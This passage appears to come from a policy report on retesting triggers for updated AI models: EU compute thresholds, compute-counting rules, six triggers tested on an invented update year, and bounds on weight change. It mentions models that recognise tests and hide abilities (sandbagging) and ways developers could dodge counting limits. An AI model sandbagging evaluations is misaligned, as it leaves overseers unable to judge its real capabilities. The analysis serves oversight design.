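The guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model differently from the original provider. In principle, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the European Commission suggests an indicative criterion: whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* states more firmly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold.

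The Commission set its threshold relative to the original model's training compute so that it would apply equally to large and small models. SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million. That much compute is 30 per cent of a base run of 10^26 operations but only 3 per cent of one of 10^27.

A company that modifies an ordinary model using more than one third of the model's original training compute must document its changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on risk assessment duties, because the Commission thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. For these companies, passing the compute threshold triggers a new assessment, but only once.

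Fine-tuning will seldom use a third as much compute as the base run. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 14 years of training on a billion tokens a day. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about 0.1 per cent of its base run's compute, over 300 times too little to reach the threshold. The thousand-example update would fall short by a factor of about 14,000. The largest enhancement that Davidson and colleagues catalogued took about 10 per cent.

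The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it forward-looking. The Commission is probably right that a modification of that size will change a model significantly, but a reader of the rule could easily and wrongly assume that smaller ones never do. The one-third threshold is defensible as a way to spare thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it would be a very poor trigger for reassessment.

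The rule also depends on the original model's training compute, which many modifiers don't know. If a company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The example model belongs in the lower group. A company that knew its true compute could use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, while one that didn't would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22, after about 56 days of the daily stream.

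Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold for a different purpose. They recommend that the United States add fine-tuning compute to a developer's total once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They base this on their estimate that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, when it reaches 14.4 per cent of the initial training compute. They accept the common view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts general capabilities rather than increasing them, but note that it can have a large effect on narrow tasks.

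Dangerous abilities may well be narrow, so an average over general tasks is the wrong way to measure them. The proposal also makes the compute count jump at 15 per cent. On a base run of 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuning that used 14.9 per cent as much compute would add nothing to the count, while fine-tuning that used 15.1 per cent would be counted in full and take the total past 10^26. SB 53 avoids this jump by keeping a running total.

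### What goes into the total

The Commission's annex on training compute is more specific than most company policies about what to count. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it sorts the compute as follows:

| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model | Yes |
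| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Some of these choices settle earlier problems. For example, a developer may leave out the recalculation that inflated the FLOP count in the biology experiment, which should bring hardware-based and token-based estimates closer together.

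Synthetic data (text that a model wrote for training) shows how much the counting rules can change a compute total. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Suppose each sample is 1,000 tokens long and the model has 10^11 weights. At two FLOP per weight per token, writing the samples takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, and training on the 10 kept takes another 6 × 10^15. If the developer publishes the samples, the compute for writing them no longer counts, and the total falls by more than three-quarters, although the model learns the same thing. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

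In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student can gain a great deal from the teacher's training, but the EU counts none of that training toward the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos propose assuming that reusing a model cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as 10^25. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model as well as the frontier model itself. Any single correction factor will be crude because the gain depends on the teacher, and a better teacher alone added 23 points to the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' model.

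Pistillo and Villalobos identify a similar saving, of 20 to 76 per cent, when a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting a new one. They would also take into account the compute used to run the model, because they estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more of it usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. No threshold in the EU act or the old executive order counted the compute used to run a model.

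Training compute is harder to count when a developer trains several copies of one model on different data, then merges them by averaging their weights or keeps them as separate branches. Suppose a developer makes five copies of the example model and trains each with a further 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Each copy then has a cumulative total of 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. If the developer merges them, the guidelines require it to count the training behind all the merged weights, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If it keeps them separate, it is unclear how to count the compute. The rule about compute that contributed to a model's capabilities suggests counting each branch alone, but the Commission also regards everything developed from one base run as a single model, which could mean counting the further training of all the branches together.

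The history of each branch is the sensible unit for retesting, because training one copy doesn't change the others. The developer would also need to decide where each count starts. If it last assessed the common ancestor, each of the five branches has 3 × 10^23 FLOP of untested training. A merged model may have abilities that no branch had, and continuing the count from only one branch would miss four-fifths of the branches' training.

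When customers train adapters, the developer needs to know whether each modification counts as its own or the customer's. The Commission would decide case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service. If the provider keeps the weights, the training could count toward the running total for the provider's own model. A thousand customers each running a job of 3 × 10^18 FLOP would add only 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a negligible share of that total, but would produce a thousand models that may behave differently.

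In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) trace part of the confusion to regulations that give separate duties to makers of models and makers of systems without clearly defining the two. After reviewing 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, such as an interface. An adapter is a set of trained parameters, so adding one would seem to change the model under that definition. A new prompt or search tool would change only the system, even if it improved the system's abilities more than an adapter would.

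The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, a margin wide enough to cover all these choices. For the example model, that is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP either way, or more than twelve years of the daily stream. This margin is acceptable for deciding which models are very large. A retesting rule would have to count training since the last assessment separately, because the margin would hide the updates the rule was meant to catch.

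### Counting only training that adds a capability

A lawmaker could avoid the problem of trivial updates by counting fine-tuning only when it gives the model new capabilities. Teaching a model to write in a company's house style would add nothing to the total, while teaching it organic chemistry would add the full compute of that training. This is fairer than a flat percentage and close to the Commission's underlying principle of looking for a significant change in what a model can do.

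Counting fine-tuning only when it creates a new capability defeats the purpose of a counter, because the developer has to test the model before and after each job to know whether to count it. The count was supposed to substitute for the results of those tests. If the tests find a new dangerous ability, the developer should begin a full assessment whatever the total. If they find nothing, the total doesn't change, even though ten such jobs might together add a gain that each test was too imprecise to detect. People would also dispute what "new" means, since much fine-tuning brings out abilities that the model had already learned in the base run.

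*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes two ways to assess how far a modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. One is to measure the change directly, by comparing the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. The other is to use proxies from the modification process, such as the fine-tuning, the computation and the amount of data.

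Comparing score profiles and comparing individual answers can give different results. Suppose a model answers 35 of 100 questions correctly both before and after modification, but only 20 of those are the same questions. The total score is unchanged, but the modified model has lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. If most of the gains were in virology, a profile with a separate score for each subject would show it. Comparing individual answers would reveal a change even if nobody had thought to separate the subjects, but it would also pick up harmless changes.

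Direct measurement would have caught the small updates that the one-third rule ignores, provided that the questions covered the right abilities. In practice, though, someone has to choose the questions, decide how much change makes a model new, and have access to both versions. A modifier may lack that access if the provider has withdrawn the original. A regulator would also have to stop companies from training on the questions. The framework is an external study and not the Commission's position, but the European Commission (2025) reports that the collection it belongs to informed the guidelines, which ultimately relied on compute, one of the proxies.

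The choice of criterion matters most for companies that modify other developers' models, because there are many of them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare regulating these companies directly, requiring the original developers to limit the risks of modification, and relying on guidance and existing liability law. If regulators choose direct rules, they need criteria that identify the companies likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. A company can raise risk by improving a model's capabilities or weakening its safeguards, and neither takes much compute. A FLOP criterion would therefore select the companies that use the most compute, which are not necessarily those creating the most risk.

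Williams and colleagues expect that rules on the original developers will be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers where modifiers can still raise risk too far. Modifiers could, for example, have to test the modified model for new dangerous capabilities. They concede that a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to find and reduce the risks, while the original developer can't predict every modification. An original developer that keeps the weights can check each fine-tuning job, as Anthropic committed to doing for customers who fine-tune through its products. It can't do this once the weights are public, and under the EU guidelines a modifier whose job uses less than one third of the original compute takes on none of a provider's duties.

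## Six possible triggers applied to one update history

Companies and lawmakers have based retesting rules on compute, calendar time and judgement, but these rules are hard to compare without a public record of updates. This section therefore applies six possible triggers to an invented year of updates to the example model, which has 10^11 weights and a base run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The gains in ability are also invented.

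The model trains every day on 10^9 tokens in batches of 10^6, or 1,000 gradient steps a day. On day 102, in month 4, the developer fine-tunes it on 1,000 worked reasoning problems of 1,000 tokens each. Five passes come to five million tokens, or five steps. In month 7 the developer trains a low-rank adapter on a customer's chemistry documents. In month 10 it runs reinforcement learning for thirty days, using 30 per cent as much compute as the base run, and releases the result.

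| Training | Steps | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 daily updates | 365,000 | 3.65 × 10^11 | 2.19 × 10^23 |
| Reasoning fine-tune, month 4 | 5 | 5 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^18 |
| Low-rank adapter, month 7 | 100 | 10^8 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Reinforcement learning, month 10 | 3.4 million | 3.4 × 10^12 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Total | 3.7 million | 3.7 × 10^12 | 2.92 × 10^24 |

The token figure for reinforcement learning assumes eight FLOP per weight per token.

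Suppose the model scores 35 per cent on a dangerous-capability test at release, against a threshold of 60. The daily updates don't change the score. The fine-tune raises it to 50. The adapter adds 20 points in one of the test's five subjects, so the average for that customer's version rises by four. Reinforcement learning raises the main model's score from 50 to 62, above the threshold. The guess about the fine-tune is the least certain, because the thousand-example experiment took 315 steps, and five very large steps might teach the model less.

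### What each rule would do

| Rule | When it calls for a test | Month 4 fine-tune | Month 7 adapter | Month 10 reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 steps | Every ten days | 0.05% of the limit | 1% of the limit | About 340 tests |
| Every 10^10 tokens | Every ten days | 0.05% of the limit | 1% of the limit | About 340 tests |
| Added compute above a third of the base run | Never | 0.0001% of the limit | 0.001% of the limit | 90% of the limit |
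| Every six months | Twice | Tested 80 days later | Tested five months later | Tested two months later |
| Fourfold rise in effective compute | After a gain of nine points | Caught if the test brings out the ability | Missed | Caught if the test brings out the ability |
| Light evaluation at every update | Daily | Caught if the test brings out the ability | Caught if the developer scores each subject separately | Caught if the test brings out the ability |

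The step and token rules give the same result because every batch holds the same number of tokens. Both would trigger a test on day 110, eight days after the fine-tune, but only because the daily updates had used up the limit. The fine-tune itself brings that test forward by seven minutes. With no daily updates, the developer could run 2,000 such fine-tuning jobs before either rule triggered a test.

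A full assessment also takes about a month, so with a test due every ten days, the developer would have to run three assessments at once or use only light evaluations. During the reinforcement learning run, the rules would require a test roughly every two hours.

The compute rule uses the one-third limit that the EU guidelines apply to companies that modify other developers' models. The limit is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the year's total is 2.92 × 10^24, so the rule triggers no test that year, even though the model has gained 27 points and crossed its capability threshold. The daily updates would bring the total to the limit 135 days into the next year, in mid-May, on a day when nothing unusual had happened.

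Under the six-month rule, the second test comes two months after the developer releases the model from month 10. For those two months, people would use a model above the threshold with safeguards meant for one below it.

The effective-compute rule is the 4x rule that Anthropic dropped in 2026. On the baseline curve used earlier, the fine-tune's 15-point gain equals a tenfold increase in compute, which triggers the rule immediately. But the model needs room to reason, and if the automated test cuts answers short, the score might rise only from 35 to 37. That equals a 1.4-fold increase in compute, which is too small to trigger the rule.

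Even when it works, the rule can fire too late. Suppose a full assessment after month 4 confirmed the score of 50. The next fourfold rise would bring the model to 59, one point below the threshold. If reinforcement learning raised the score at a steady rate, the model would reach 60 two and a half days later. The developer would have to stop the run to have any chance of finishing an assessment before then.

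Testing at every update removes the wait and takes little compute. An 868-question test, the length of the harder multiple-choice test in the biology experiment, would use 0.006 per cent of a day's training compute at 200 tokens a question. Letting the model write 7,000 tokens per answer would raise that to 0.2 per cent, so there is no need to limit the model's reasoning to save compute.

Chance is a bigger problem. On a test of that length, with a score around 40 per cent, a rise of about four points would happen by luck once in twenty comparisons, or about 18 times over 365 daily tests. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It would raise the threshold to about 8.5 points, nearly the same as the 4x rule's nine. The corrected daily test is therefore rather insensitive to small gains, although it does react within a day.

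Makers of medical software have the same problem in reverse, since they fear that a series of updates will make a product worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies "bio-creep", a gradual decline that is approved because each update looks acceptable compared with the previous one. Simple approval rules often allowed it in the paper's simulations. A dangerous ability could increase gradually in the same way, which is another reason to compare each daily score with that of the last fully assessed version.

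*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) deals with developers who test successive updates on the same data and adjust the product in response, and so can end up fitting the test. Earlier work guarded against this by reporting results only in coarse steps and applying the Bonferroni correction, which Feng and colleagues consider too strict when most updates are improvements or resemble one another. Their methods account for the resemblance, and they approved substantially more good updates while controlling the rate of bad approvals. A safety tester would want a different trade-off, because a false alarm wastes a month of work and a missed rise may be far worse. The warning about reuse still applies, because a developer that keeps adjusting an update until its score falls below the trigger will tend to release versions that scored low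 by luck.

### The case for counting

None of the counters performs well in the invented year, but they have advantages that tests lack. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the most suitable first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. Several of their reasons also apply to updates. A developer can calculate compute easily and before training starts. In month 9 the developer already knows that the next run will use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it can book outside experts and plan to hold back the updated model until they finish. Effective compute can be calculated only after the developer has trained and tested the model, a drawback that Williams and colleagues also list.

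Outsiders can also check compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out chips can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. Checking a capability score may require access that a developer would be reluctant to give.

A count also doesn't depend on how the model behaves under test. A model that had learned to recognise tests and hold back could score 35 on all 365 daily evaluations. Experimenters have deliberately built models with hidden abilities, so this failure is at least possible. The chips would still perform the same number of operations however the model answered, which is probably the best argument for keeping a counter of some kind for anyone who worries mainly about deceptive models.

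Heim and Koessler would not count updates. They recommend measuring only the base run's compute, because the scaling laws describe the base run, fine-tuning uses little compute by comparison, and a new count for every fine-tuned version would be burdensome. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as the base run, and at most about 14 per cent, except for one small robotics model. That reason is now much weaker because developers have multiplied the compute they use for reinforcement learning, but the other two still hold. For updated models they suggest new capability evaluations periodically and whenever an update amounts to a new model family, which is closer to the six-month rule than to any trigger that counts compute or updates.

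A counter would be much easier to defend if someone could prove how far a given amount of training can change a model. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* considers an approach for models that learn while in use, in which a provider works out the largest change in behaviour that a certain amount of fine-tuning can cause and allows for it before release. According to the paper, no known technique could do this, and one seemed unlikely to appear soon.

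### Staying under the limit

A developer can keep a count low without training any less. If the invented developer used batches of 10^7 tokens instead of 10^6, it would take 100 steps a day, and the step rule would require a test only every 100 days. Larger batches would not affect the token rule, but the developer could avoid it by training ten copies of the model on 9 × 10^9 tokens each and then merging them. No copy would reach the limit of 10^10 tokens, although the merged model would draw on nine times that many. Splitting training into successive jobs is easier to deal with. A rule that checks each job separately would miss any number of jobs just below the limit, but a running total since the last assessment would include them all.

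Williams and colleagues note that a company could stop just short of a compute limit, or arrange its training to need less compute. The invented developer finished the year at 97 per cent of the one-third limit, and an outsider could not tell from that figure whether it had stayed under the limit deliberately or by chance.

Heim and Koessler expect little evasion of this kind, because a developer who cuts compute on a base run gets a weaker and therefore less risky model. That reasoning does not extend to updates. In the invented year, the month 4 fine-tune used the same number of steps, tokens and FLOP as seven minutes of ordinary daily training, but it added 15 points while those seven minutes added none.

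One possible trigger is the subject of the training data. Williams and colleagues include training on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear data among their criteria for identifying risky modifications, but warn that such data may be impossible to separate from general biology. In the invented year, this criterion might catch the chemistry adapter but would miss the fine-tune in month 4, because reasoning problems contain nothing that a filter for dangerous subjects would flag.

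### Counts as a backstop

Counters and tests fail for different reasons, which suggests using them together. In a staged design, the developer runs a light evaluation at every update and a full assessment when scores rise. The developer also runs a full assessment after a certain amount of training, even if scores on the light evaluations haven't risen.

Suppose the backstop is added compute of 1 per cent of the base run, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP, since the last full assessment. The daily updates take 150 days to use that much. If the light evaluations cut answers short and missed the fine-tune, the full assessment on day 150 would catch it, seven weeks after it happened. That is much later than day 110 under the step rule, but the developer would need one full assessment in that time instead of fifteen.

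The count would start again on day 150 and reach the limit about four hours into the reinforcement learning run. After that, it would reach the limit roughly once a day, because the run uses 1 per cent of the base run's compute daily. No developer can complete thirty full assessments in thirty days. A sensible version of the trigger would treat a planned run as one event, with light evaluations of checkpoints and a full assessment before release. The developer knows the size of the run in advance, so it can arrange this before training starts.

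This design would need two full assessments in the year, compared with 36 under the step rule even without the reinforcement learning. The developer would learn before release that the model was above its threshold. The one-third rule would never trigger that assessment, and the six-month rule would trigger it two months too late. The drawback is that for seven weeks after the fine-tune, the developer would believe it had a 25-point margin when the margin was ten points.

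The backstop helps only if the full assessment can find what the light evaluation missed. That assessment may well depend on the model's honesty, even though the count that triggers it does not. If the assessors repeated the same automated questions, they would get the same reassuring score on day 150. They would have to let the model think for longer, give it tools and fine-tune a copy on good demonstrations. In the password experiments, such fine-tuning often recovered the hidden ability.

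The limit of 1 per cent is arbitrary and needs revising as results come in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, proposes something similar for base runs. It favours compute as the main trigger and treats evaluations as too incomplete to trigger a pause directly, but useful for adjusting the compute limit over time. It also suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. The invented developer could lower its own limit whenever a backstop assessment found a large gain that the light evaluations had missed. It would learn slowly this way, because two clean assessments in a year would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the light evaluations miss a serious gain less than 78 per cent of the time.

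The 4x rule missed the adapter because its light evaluation tracks an average score. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* proposes adding up the absolute changes across all measured capabilities, which gives 20 points for the adapter. If each capability keeps moving in the same direction, this measure also adds up over successive updates, so a developer could not hide a large shift by splitting it into small steps. However, it counts losses of ability the same as gains, and a retesting rule would do better to sum only the gains.

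Aviation regulators have long sorted changes by size. Williams and colleagues describe how they separate minor changes to an aircraft, which do not appreciably affect things like weight, balance or structural strength, from major ones. A company that wants to make a modification such as fitting new winglets has to show how they affect the whole aircraft, and a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate. Engineers can usually predict what a winglet will do to an aircraft's balance, but an AI developer has to run a test to learn whether a change to a model was minor. A staged design therefore needs light evaluations at every update, including the small ones.

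### Limiting how far the weights move

A developer could also limit where the weights end up, regardless of the amount of training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a safe region around the tested weights in the form of a box, which sets a minimum and maximum value for each weight. They check a box by passing these ranges through the network, which gives every possible answer to a question a lowest and a highest possible score. If the right answer's lowest score beats every other answer's highest, the model gets that question right with any weights inside the box. They enlarge the box as long as accuracy stays above a chosen minimum.

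The guarantee holds for any data, training method or number of steps. Splitting jobs or changing the batch size does not affect it, which is an advantage over a counter. Checking a box takes at most about four times the compute of running the network normally.

They certified only accuracy on earlier tasks, but their method leaves the choice of property open, so a developer could in principle try to certify a ceiling on a dangerous ability. With an 868-question test, their allowance for sampling error would be about 4.2 points at 95 per cent confidence, so certifying a ceiling of 60 would require the worst score anywhere in the box to stay below about 56. The certificate would cover only that kind of question, asked in that way. If the model reasoned for thousands of tokens before answering, the ranges would have to pass through the network once per token and would probably become too wide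 to be useful.

The example model's size is the more immediate obstacle. The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified from end to end has two small layers that read images of handwritten digits and one layer that picks the digit. By a rough count, it has fewer than 70,000 weights, so the example model is over a million times larger. With a bigger image network, and with language models from OpenAI and others, they froze the network and certified only a small classifier on top of it. They acknowledge that the ranges get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and that the early layers of a deep network can end up with almost no room to change.

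A simpler bound needs no box and applies to a model of any size, but it proves much less. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) relates the rate of unsafe answers, R, to how far the weights have moved after T steps:

|R(after T steps) − R(start)| ≤ L × distance moved ≤ L × α × Γ × (1 − |q|^T) / (1 − |q|)

L is the most R can change per unit of movement, α is the learning rate, and Γ is the largest a step can be before the learning rate scales it. The training method pulls the weights back towards their starting point, and q is the share of the accumulated change that survives each pull. If q is 0.99, the last factor never exceeds 100, however long training continues. Without the pull, q is 1 and the last factor is T, the number of steps.

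That last case comes closest to proving that step limits work, because it means 10,000 steps can change the rate of unsafe answers by at most 10,000 × L × α × Γ. But the paper's experiments don't estimate L or Γ. L can be large, and if a model always picks its most likely next token, a tiny change in its weights can change its answer. The bound also limits improvement as much as deterioration, and the paper calls it "not a safety certificate".

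The effect of a limit on weight movement depends heavily on L. In the two-weight model from the theorem about hidden changes, each unit of movement changed the first version's output by about 1.4 and the second's by 10. A developer who set the limit using the first version would allow the second's output to change about seven times as much.

Researchers have found tighter bounds over very short runs. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) probes a model at the start of training a low-rank adapter and estimates which facts it might forget. In 34,256 checks across 112 conditions, the model never forgot a fact that the most complete version of the bound had certified. But that version failed to certify many facts that the model retained, and the formal guarantee covers only a simplified linear stand-in for the model. The runs also lasted only 40 or 80 steps, less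 than two hours of the invented developer's daily training. The bound doesn't cover newly gained knowledge, which a safety test has to find.

A limit on movement would be easier to enforce if outsiders could check it without seeing the weights. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, design cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within a declared limit on its overall size, its rank or the number of weights it changed. For overall size, the developer multiplies the change by random patterns of plus and minus ones and proves that the sums are small, which is unlikely if the change was large. The proof's length depends on the kind of limit, not the size of the model. They tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the invented year, a regulator could use such a proof to confirm that the month 7 adapter had the rank the developer claimed, but not to find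 out what chemistry the adapter had learned. Shang and colleagues say that safety testing is still necessary alongside their proofs.
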